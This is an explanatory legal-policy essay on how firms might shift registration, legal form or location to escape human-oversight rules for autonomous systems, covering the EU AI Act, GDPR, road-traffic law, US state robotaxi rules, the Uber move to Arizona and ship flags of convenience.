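# Jurisdiction shopping to avoid human-control rules for autonomous systems

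## What human-control rules require, and what ties each one to a place

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing a country or state for its law in order to avoid a stricter law elsewhere. Shipowners have done it for about a century, and companies do something similar when they choose where to incorporate. The practice is now relevant to newer laws that require someone to keep a person in charge of an autonomous system, which is a machine or program that acts without waiting for instructions at every step. Software that sorts job applications can be such a system, and so can a driverless car. Can the company behind the system escape this duty by changing its address, register entry or legal form while the system keeps doing the same work for the same people?

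A human-control rule is a legal duty that requires one of two levels of human involvement. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Under a human-on-the-loop requirement, the system acts by itself, but a person must watch it and be able to intervene or stop it.

No human-control rule applies everywhere. Each has a connecting factor, the fact that brings a case under a country's law. This may be where a vessel is registered, where a machine operates or where somebody uses the result. A move defeats a rule only if it changes that fact, so a drafter has to check each connecting factor against three escape routes. The first is registration, where an owner enters the ship, vehicle or company in a permissive state's register but keeps operating in the same place. The second is legal form, where someone places the system in a company whose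 governing law requires no human manager, hoping that nobody then bears the duty. The third is relocation, where the operator moves staff, machines or the whole activity to a permissive country.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed rules considered here. Its oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The Act divides the duties between the provider,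 who develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or something similar, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as published in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, adds that the safeguards should, where appropriate, include operating limits that the system cannot override.

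Article 14 mostly requires human-on-the-loop oversight. It does not oblige a person to approve each output, and the abilities it lists are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate.

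The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months where they control them. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must inform the people about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions. Neither article fixes where the overseer has to be. As written, a company in Madrid could give the job to a contractor in Manila without breaching either article, provided the contractor has the training and the authority to stop the system. A drafter who wants the overseer nearby would have to add that requirement.

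None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The same amendment settled the scope of an exemption for high-risk systems already on the EU market when the duties begin. These systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. A vendor who wants to avoid Article 14 may therefore gain more by launching early in the EU than by leaving it. The size of that advantage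 depends on what will count as a significant change, since developers revise AI products constantly.

For physical machines, the Act mostly leaves human-oversight requirements to sector laws. Cars, aircraft, marine equipment and, since the July amendment, industrial machinery fall under Section B of Annex I, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly. The sector laws for those products are meant to adopt equivalent requirements later, and the Commission must ensure that those for machinery apply by 2 August 2028. Whether a driverless tractor or a warehouse robot needs a human overseer therefore depends on the relevant sector law and its own connecting factor.

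### Data protection, road traffic and US state law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is older and already applies. Since May 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions needed for a contract, made with explicit consent or authorised by law. For contract and consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. The GDPR applies to organisations with an establishment in the Union wherever they process the data, so they cannot avoid it by moving their servers. It also applies to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Because the article covers only decisions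 based "solely" on automated processing, adding a person to the process may take a decision outside it. This gives organisations a reason to use nominal human control, where somebody is formally in charge but cannot, or does not, affect the outcome. Courts have had to rule on how much involvement counts.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets the driver requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on operation. This exception applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. A car that may lawfully drive itself in Germany therefore gains no right to do so in France, wherever it is registered. The rules on who must be aboard a ship, by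 contrast, largely follow its flag, which is why shipping has the longest record of owners avoiding rules by registering elsewhere.

In the United States, which is not a party to the Vienna Convention, the states make most of these rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with regulations on automated decision-making technology issued by California's privacy regulator. The regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, schooling and health care. Residents can generally opt out, though a business may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. They are tied to California by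 two conditions: the company must be of a certain size and do business in the state, and the decision must be about a California resident. A company that meets these conditions is covered even if it is incorporated in another state, such as Nevada.

Much like Article 34 bis, state rules on driverless cars apply where the car drives, but they differ from state to state. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and while it tests without a driver it must keep a communication link to a remote operator. A 2017 Texas statute allowed cars to drive with nobody aboard and treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. In 2025 the legislature added a requirement for state authorisation of commercial services. A company that registers its fleet in Austin must still follow California's rules when driving in San Francisco, but it can avoid them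 by operating the fleet in Austin instead.

### How the AI Act decides who is covered

Territorial scope is the subject of the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, and three of its entries decide most cases.

The provider's entry covers anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service in the Union, whether they are established there or in a third country. Placing on the market means making a system available on the Union market for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the Union, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. A provider that moves its headquarters from Dublin to Dubai but keeps its European customers is therefore still covered.

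The Act covers deployers that are established or located in the Union. Of the three entries, this one is the easiest to avoid by relocating, because it depends on where the firm is. If it were the only entry, a deployer could avoid the Act simply by leaving the Union.

The entry on output closes most of that gap. It covers providers and deployers in a third country "where the output produced by the AI system is used ...". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The European Commission's text of *Recital 22* describes the case the drafters had in mind. A company in the Union hires a foreign company to do work for which the foreign company uses a high-risk system. The system processes data abroad that was lawfully collected in the Union, and the foreign company sends back the result. The system is never placed on the Union market or used in the Union. The recital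 extends the Act to this arrangement "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation" and to protect people located in the Union.

Under the recital, the Act covers foreign firms to the extent that the output "is intended to be used in the Union", but the article does not mention intention. Suppose a Brazilian firm scores applicants for a Brazilian client, and the client passes the scores to its Lisbon office without telling the firm. The firm is covered under the article's wording but probably not under the recital's. The broader reading is stronger, because a recital guides interpretation and cannot override an operative article. However, that reading would hold a firm to duties it could not foresee, and a court might well be reluctant to go that far.

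These definitions leave little room for the legal-form route. A deployer may be a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or any "other body" using a system under its authority, and the definition of a provider is equally wide. A company with no human manager is still a legal person. If it deploys a high-risk system in the Union, Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to natural persons, which rules out an AI system. The Act does not settle whom an authority would pursue if such a company ignored the duty.

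The EU AI Act excludes some activities because of their purpose, wherever they happen. It does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army, a private contractor or any other entity. The exclusion extends to output from a foreign system if the output is used in the Union only for those purposes. Other law therefore governs autonomous weapons. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells a drone-vision system to an army and also to a port operator for security patrols is exempt for the army's system but not for the port operator's. Foreign public authorities cooperating with EU police and courts have a narrower exemption, which depends on adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The Act also excludes scientific research and purely personal use.

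### Complying with the letter of the Act

A company that cannot leave the Act's territory may still try to exploit its wording. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) went through the Act as an adversary would and catalogued strategies for "avoision", a borrowed term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its intent and makes economic sense. They sort these strategies into three tiers by what the firm is trying to avoid. In the first, the firm tries to fall outside the Act's scope, so that none of it applies. In the second, it claims an exemption, for instance for research or open-source software. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. Their example of the third tier from outside AI is a 2001 Chrysler model,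 designed with dimensions that let it count as a light truck under US environmental rules and imported as a passenger car for the lower tax.

Several of the strategies rely on putting a person in the wrong place. In what the paper calls a human veneer, a firm adds a person on top of an AI system so that it can argue the combination is no longer "machine-based" or autonomous, and so is not legally an AI system. The veneer may remove very little of the risk, because people tend to over-rely on machine advice. If the argument worked, it would also remove the Article 14 safeguards against that over-reliance, so adding a person would let the firm avoid a rule meant to secure human control.

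However, the argument looks weak on the text. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among their outputs, and Article 14 expressly refers to systems that inform decisions taken by people. The Commission's draft guidelines also count against the argument. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. The guidelines would not bind a court even in final form.

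An arrangement that puts the human decision-makers outside the Union is harder to dismiss. The AI runs abroad and gives its output to people there, who use it to make their own decision, and only that decision goes to Europe. The firm can then argue that the output was used in the third country and that only a human judgment reached the Union. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the drafters foresaw something close to this in Recital 22, but they doubt that the recital covers it, because it also refers to output "produced by those systems". The Commission's statement about human involvement does not help either, because it concerns how systems are classified, not the territorial reach of Article 2.

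The strength of the argument depends on what the people abroad do. If they forward a machine's ranking under their own name, the ranking is still the output and is still used in the Union. If they read each file and often depart from the ranking, there is a respectable case for calling the decision theirs. A person is then deciding, but without any of the training, logging or notice that Articles 14 and 26 require. An authority would need to know how often the reviewers disagree with the machine. Logs could show this, but the foreign firm has to keep them only if the Act applies to it.

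Software can also do the wrapping. In the paper's example, several AI models abroad label a video by its speech, images and sound, and a conventional rule-based program, also abroad, merges the labels into one tag. Only the tag is sent to the EU, where a search service uses it. It is debatable whether European users are then using the output of an AI system. It would be hard to call that debatable in the case of server placement, which the paper also lists.

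The entry for deployers depends on where the deployer is, not where its computers are, and the entry for output depends on neither. US experience suggests that moving computers elsewhere does not persuade judges either. When Google faced a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the conduct had occurred on remote cloud servers. The district court refused to dismiss the case, pointing to photographs of Illinois residents uploaded through an Illinois internet address.

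The strategies in the other two tiers matter less for human control. The open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems, so publishing the code does not remove the oversight duty. The research exemption ends when a system goes on the market. Relabelling has more potential. A firm could present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model with education as one of its many uses, to avoid the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, if a provider presents a system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the disclaimed use.

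Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under the Act, which was new when they wrote, so they relied on precedents from other fields. They caution that courts had not yet interpreted the text and that some of the strategies may prove implausible. They mainly recommend that EU lawmakers state, by amendment or in technical standards, that systems with human or software veneers remain in scope. An amendment seems safer for the wrapper abroad, since a technical standard can hardly extend a regulation's territorial reach.

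### A hiring tool run from abroad

Suppose a company in a country with no AI law runs a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Light regulation is easy to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped in binding law, though it covered rules for general-purpose models, not oversight of hiring software. In the European Union, the tool would be high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment among the Annex III uses whose duties now start in December 2027, and the law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as covering both the analysis and the filtering of applications wherever they may restrict access to jobs. This example assumes that date has passed and the exemption for older systems does not cover the tool.

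In the first case, the client is in the Union, say a hospital group in Lyon that buys access to the tool and runs it on its own applicants. The tool company is based abroad, but it has supplied a system for use in the Union, so it is a covered provider and must meet the design duties of Article 14. The hospital group is a deployer located in the Union and must assign a competent overseer under Article 26. The GDPR also applies to the hospital group, including its Article 22 if the tool rejects applicants with no human involvement.

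The hospital group might instead hand the whole task to a recruitment agency abroad, which runs the tool under its own authority and sends back a shortlist. This closely matches the arrangement in Recital 22, and the agency is covered because the output is used in Lyon. The human-wrapper argument is relevant only if the agency's staff draw up the shortlist themselves, using the tool's ranking as one source among several.

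The law is much less clear when the employer is outside the Union and the applicants are inside it. Suppose a Singapore bank uses the tool to fill a post in Singapore, and some of the applicants live in Spain. The bank is not located in the Union, nobody has supplied the tool there, and the bank's recruiters read the ranking and make their decision in Singapore. The EU AI Act lists affected persons located in the Union among those it applies to, but the natural reading is that this gives the applicants in Spain whatever rights the Act creates for them, without making the bank a covered deployer. To bring the bank under the Act, they would have to argue that the tool's output is used where its effects fall. That argument is stronger if the job is in the Union, for instance remote work from Valencia, and perhaps also if the tool itself sends rejections to people in Spain. It is uncertain whether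 the GDPR would help them, since inviting applications is not obviously an offer of services, though a tool that tracked applicants' behaviour online would come closer to monitoring. A lawmaker who wants to protect such applicants should name the location of the affected person as a connecting factor in its own right.

If a Singapore bank ranks Singapore applicants for a Singapore post, the case meets none of the connecting factors in the AI Act or the GDPR's rules for foreign companies. Perhaps more surprisingly, the toolmaker need not have moved abroad to reach this result. Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that supply systems in the Union, and its entry on output concerns firms in third countries. On that wording, a developer in Milan that sells a hiring tool only to customers in Asia does not have to design it for human oversight under Article 14, although the GDPR would still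 govern any personal data the developer itself processed.

The table lists each rule and the connecting factor that ties it to a place. A "paper move" means a new registration, place of incorporation or legal form while the activity stays the same.

| Rule | Connecting factor | Does a paper move defeat it? | Does physical relocation defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 14, through the market (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Supply of the system in the Union | No | No, unless the provider also gives up supply in the Union |
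| AI Act Article 26, through the deployer (same dates) | Deployer established or located in the Union | No, while the deployer keeps a presence there | Yes, if the output is not used in the Union either |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, through the output (same dates) | Output used in the Union | No | No; unsettled where people abroad turn the output into a decision of their own |
| GDPR Article 22 (in application) | Establishment in the Union, or offering goods or services to people there or monitoring them | No | Only if the organisation also stops serving and monitoring people in the Union |
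| Vienna Convention driver requirement and Article 34 bis (in force) | Territory in which the vehicle drives | No | Yes, but only for driving done elsewhere |
| California rules on automated decisions (compliance from January 2027) | Business done in California and a decision about a resident | No | No, while the company still does business there |
| State rules on driverless cars (in force) | Road on which the car drives | No | Yes, but only for driving done in another state |

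## Working out whether moving pays, and who has moved

Even when a move would take a company outside a human-control rule, the company may decide to stay. Moving costs money and can cost customers. A drafter can estimate the temptation with a simple test: moving pays when the yearly compliance cost it saves exceeds the yearly cost of moving plus the expected loss of market. As a formula:

saved compliance cost > cost of moving + (chance of exclusion × profit at stake)

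For a human-control rule, the saved cost is mainly the wages of the people who supervise the system or approve its actions, plus whatever the company loses by waiting for them. The cost of moving includes one-off expenses, spread over the years the company expects to stay away. Exclusion means losing the market with the strict rule, because an authority bans the product or customers there stop buying it.

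Suppose a company spends 4 million a year on human supervision, would pay 1 million a year to move, and earns 50 million a year in the strict market (all figures are invented). Moving gains it 3 million a year if it keeps its customers. Since 3 million is 6% of 50 million, moving pays only if the yearly chance of exclusion from that market is below 6%. On average, the company gains half a million a year if the chance is 5% and loses 2 million if it is 10%.

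The threshold depends heavily on how much the company earns in the strict market. The table keeps the gain at 3 million and changes only the profit at stake.

| Profit at stake (invented figures) | Moving pays if the chance of exclusion is |
|---|---|
| 150 million, for instance if exclusion would last three years | below 2% |
| 50 million | below 6% |
| 10 million | below 30% |
| Nothing, because the company has no customers in the strict market | anything up to 100% |

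Moving therefore does pay for a company with no customers in the strict market, which gains 3 million a year whatever the authorities there do. This holds only if the rule depends on where the company operates. The Milan developer that sells hiring tools only to Asia has no Article 14 costs to avoid by moving. Companies have the most reason to leave when they operate under a location-based rule and sell elsewhere.

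A rule tied to the market changes the calculation for companies with customers there. If such a company moves and keeps selling, the duty still applies, so it can save the 4 million only by breaking the law. Its chance of exclusion is then the chance that an authority notices and acts. If it leaves the market lawfully, it loses the whole 50 million to save 3 million.

The test is rough. Nobody knows the chance of exclusion in advance, and fines would add to the loss. The permissive country may also tighten its own law before the move has paid for itself, which is similar to what happened to Uber in Arizona.

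### Uber's move from California to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. It did not have the permit California required for testing autonomous vehicles. Somerville and Sage's *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* reports that the state's definition covered vehicles capable of driving "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber replied that its prototypes could not yet do this and compared them to cars with driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*. This is close to the human veneer that Yew and colleagues describe, because Uber used the person in the seat as its reason for ignoring the rules on autonomous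 vehicles.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles rejected the argument. On 21 December it moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016). It also offered to help Uber get a permit quickly (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). The cars left for Arizona by truck the next day. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative (Galvan, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*, 2016).

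By testing in Arizona, Uber avoided California's permit and the duties that came with it, which included special insurance, a training programme for test drivers, and reports on crashes and driver takeovers. Arizona required neither a special permit nor such reports. Uber still kept a safety driver in the car, as California would have required, so the move reduced the information the state collected about the tests but did not remove the human on the loop.

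The permit fee was only 150 dollars, so Uber benefited from moving mostly by avoiding delay and disclosure. The move was also cheap and carried little risk, so even a small benefit could justify it. A test programme earns almost nothing, and California had not shut the company out. It issued Uber a permit in March 2017, and Uber resumed testing there while continuing in Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The Board also found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on the safety driver, who was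 looking at a phone, to step in.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks, supervising its drivers poorly, and having no adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Together, these failures left human control of the car nominal. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

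Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona programme in May. The NTSB recommended that Arizona adopt a requirement fairly close to the permit Uber had gone there to avoid. Developers would have to apply before testing, with a plan for handling crash risks and inattentive drivers.

California's permit probably would not have saved Herzberg. California also allowed a single test driver, and a yearly report on takeovers would not have revealed that a driver was watching a phone. Drafters can learn more from the case about what a human-control rule must contain than about relocation. Test cars in both states had a person behind the wheel, but neither state effectively checked whether that person was paying attention.

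### Where robotaxi companies went in 2025 and 2026

Tesla came closest to repeating Uber's choice. In June 2025 it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where rides began the following month, an employee sat behind the wheel because Tesla lacked California's permits for a driverless service. In September 2026 it put Cybercabs without steering wheels on the road in Austin. Passengers cannot control these cars in an emergency, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Choosing Texas let Tesla remove the employee from the car, but the service still had problems a year after its launch, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

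Other companies have not avoided California. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Uber, which trucked its cars out of San Francisco ten years ago, now works with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. The three chose the Bay Area as their first market, although California's rules are stricter than Texas's, and plan to launch there in late 2026. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reports that Houston will follow by mid-2027. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a September 2026 commentary, calls the state's permitting slow and bureaucratic but acknowledges progress there.

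A robotaxi in Austin cannot pick up a passenger in San Francisco, so a company that stays out of California gives up the profit it could make there. It can instead enter both states and follow each one's rules, since most of the cost of developing the technology is the same either way. Differences between states' rules therefore affect where a company launches first, and how much human supervision it provides in each state, more than whether it enters the stricter market.

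Texas has also become less permissive. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane, and in April another drove into floodwater, as ABC13 Houston reported in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Texas now requires driverless fleets to have emergency response plans as well as state authorisation, after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

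Federal law also applies in Texas, so a company that picks a lenient state avoids only state rules. Bode (2026) reported on the news site Techdirt that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety standards, is investigating the Cybercabs in Austin. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had obtained a two-year exemption through the federal process.

### Threats, withheld products and relocation by AI companies

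Online services are easier to move than taxis. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines initial coin offerings (sales of new crypto tokens) that US enforcement may have pushed to Europe. It notes that buyers anywhere could reach these sales and that issuers could move them at potentially low cost. Much AI software shares these features. But evidence that AI companies relocate to avoid rules is thin, partly because people count threats to leave and delayed launches as relocations.

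Threats to leave are the most common response. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and that September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. A threat is easy to make and may win concessions while a law is still in draft, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do once the law is in force.

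OpenAI told the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that developers choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance, and that expensive requirements would encourage them to train elsewhere. This is plausible for copyright law, which depends on where the copying happens. It matters much less for the EU AI Act's oversight duties, which do not depend on where a model is trained.

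OpenAI's best-known warning about "regulatory arbitrage" is about uneven enforcement, not about companies moving. In its submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) argued that China benefits when individual American states pass AI laws, because the states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) presents this as a warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, which the submission does not say.

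Abiri argues more broadly that well-designed rules cost less than companies claim and sometimes help them. In the regulatory sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator, for example, firms test products under supervision. Participants' funding rose by 15%, and the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Abiri concedes, however, that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than 50 billion dollars a year.

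This is an argument that the saved compliance cost in the test is small. It is fair as a criticism of badly inflated estimates, but most of the evidence is about funding and innovation, and little is about where companies locate. A sandbox also gives firms individual help from the regulator, which a duty to employ human supervisors does not. If a rule requires a person to approve every action, the cost grows with the number of actions and could become very large.

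Some companies go beyond threats and withhold a product, but they give up customers by doing so rather than escape the rule. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU until the following spring, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta held back a model there the same year that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Neither company was objecting to human oversight. When a product is withheld, the people a rule protects have less access to the technology but are not exposed to an unsupervised system.

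The clearest case of a company withdrawing and then returning is OpenAI in Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had no EU office for the authority to close at the time, but access to Italian users was enough to make compliance worthwhile.

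Actual relocations are much harder to find, and those on record usually have other causes. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but reports linked the move mainly to US restrictions on investment and chips. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, though the submission that reported it stressed shortages of capital and talent. No well-documented case shows an AI developer moving country to escape a human-control rule. This offers little reassurance, because the EU's main oversight duties have yet to begin, so companies have had few such rules to escape.

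### A race to the bottom, or rules that spread

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar, expects companies to find ways around strict rules once they apply. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares AI to offshore finance, in which owners spread assets over several countries so that no single authority can see or reach the whole arrangement. He imagines a firm trying to sway a neighbouring country's election with AI-written misinformation. A Bermuda holding company runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a rented Brazilian data centre, using data bought from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey. States then compete for this business by loosening their rules, as they have done for trusts and company registrations.

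Nussbaum points out that shipowners have escaped rules by registering ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, even though ships are huge and easy to track. Nussbaum argues that software should be easier to hide. The comparison is persuasive about detection, but registering a ship in another country changes much of the law that applies aboard it, while registering an AI company elsewhere does not take its service outside the EU AI Act. In the election example, the target country could outlaw the content whatever the company's structure, but it would have difficulty finding out who was responsible and holding them liable.

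The analogy therefore applies best to small operators with hidden owners and little to lose. Both their chance of being excluded and the profit they have at stake may be close to zero. Nussbaum recognises that the most effective systems in 2023 belonged to large firms with reputations to protect, but predicts that smaller, cheaper models will spread to others. That prediction has held up well, since anyone can now download capable models and run them on rented computers.

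Bradford's "Brussels effect" describes the opposite outcome, in which a large market with strict rules can set the standard for other countries without their agreement, because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make several versions. Bradford says this requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to set strict rules, an activity that is hard to move elsewhere, and a company that finds it impractical to split its product or conduct between markets. Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C charging ports after an EU mandate is an example.

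Whether AI meets the last condition is disputed, and Schwab and colleagues report both sides in their August 2026 mapping of twenty "middle powers". One argument is that a provider can sell the same model everywhere and give the full EU documentation only to European customers, which makes compliance easy to split. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive.

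Human-control rules probably divide similarly, into design requirements and staffing duties. A stop button or a screen that explains the system's output is part of the product, and once a developer has built it for Europe, including it everywhere costs little. An overseer's wage is a recurring cost, and a company can employ an overseer in Lyon and none in Singapore while using identical software in both places. Article 14's design requirements may therefore spread beyond the Union, but the staffing duty in Article 26 probably will not. Being able to staff each country separately also makes leaving Europe less attractive, since a company can save on supervision elsewhere without giving up its European customers.

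Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat both outcomes as results of strategic choices by states and companies. In their model, a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to foreign conduct that has effects at home. Finally, companies may leave the market. Each side weighs the downsides of its options at each step, so a company deciding whether to evade has to predict how far the regulator will go. The chance of exclusion in the relocation test therefore depends partly on what the government chooses to do.

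They consider four international outcomes: separate national rules with some tolerated evasion, harmonisation, one market's rules spreading to others (the Brussels effect), and full fragmentation into incompatible national systems. They expect governments to insist on their own rules where strategic interests are strongest and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, and they warn that companies may capture regulators and push several countries towards weak rules at once. A company that succeeds in this has no need to move. They support their stylised model with examples instead of estimates, so it is more useful for identifying the choices than for predicting how often companies will evade the rules.

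### Are smaller AI countries undercutting the others?

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues found signs that countries with small AI industries are regulating more strictly than some with larger ones. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample, and Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Japan, Singapore and India, which have larger technology industries, rely mainly on guidance and voluntary tools. If countries were competing for AI companies by offering weak rules, those with small AI industries might be expected to go furthest, as small states did with ship registers.

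One explanation is that a country with few AI developers has little to lose by regulating them and no strong domestic lobby against doing so. It mostly imports AI, so its government represents people who use AI or bear its effects more than companies that build it. Panama's position in shipping is different, because it earns fees from owners whose ships may rarely visit.

The finding is weaker evidence against undercutting than it first appears. At the end of July 2026, none of the four countries had enacted its bill. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI, so developers looking for light regulation already had many options without any jurisdiction competing to offer it. Switzerland had only one relevant instrument, and an expert reviewer attributed this to the country's reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the Union. Because the mapping focuses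 on general-purpose models, it also provides limited evidence about human-control rules.

The researchers picked jurisdictions with some influence in markets, regional politics or international negotiations, which leaves out most of the small states that might sell registrations to foreign companies. Just one such state could let companies escape a rule tied to registration, even if all the other countries tightened their laws.

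## What open ship registries did to safety and working conditions

Shipping shows what can happen when small states sell registrations to foreign owners. A ship's flag state is the country where it is registered, and that country's law governs the ship almost entirely on the high seas, wherever the owner lives. A closed registry accepts only ships whose owners or crew have ties to the country, while an open registry accepts foreign-owned ships. Critics call an open registry's flag a flag of convenience.

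### How a ship changes flag

The shipowner applies to the new register, often through a lawyer or other agent. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, describes how a careful register then proceeds in its non-binding *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026). The register checks the owner's company papers and the identity of the people behind the company, and compares the names with sanctions lists. It also checks the ship's IMO number, which stays the same for the ship's lifetime, whatever its flag. The ship needs insurance and a certificate from a classification society, a private organisation that surveys hulls and machinery.

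A ship may not have two flags at once, so the old register has to remove it and issue a deletion certificate. If that certificate is not ready, the new register may grant provisional registration once the owner proves that they own the ship and that nobody else has a claim on it. The new flag state's consulates or authorised agents can handle the application, so the ship never has to visit that state.

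The guidelines set no fee or deadline. Initial registration for a large cargo ship typically costs some thousands of dollars plus yearly charges, and provisional papers can be ready within a day or two if the documents are in order. The savings can be far larger: in 1999 the American company SeaLand had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags and saved up to 3.5 million dollars a year on each. The relocation test therefore has a clear answer for most shipowners, because moving costs little and a foreign-flagged ship can still call at nearly all the same ports, so the owner risks almost no loss of market. The main exception is domestic routes, which the United States, for instance, reserves for American-flagged ships. An owner who wants that trade must keep the American flag.

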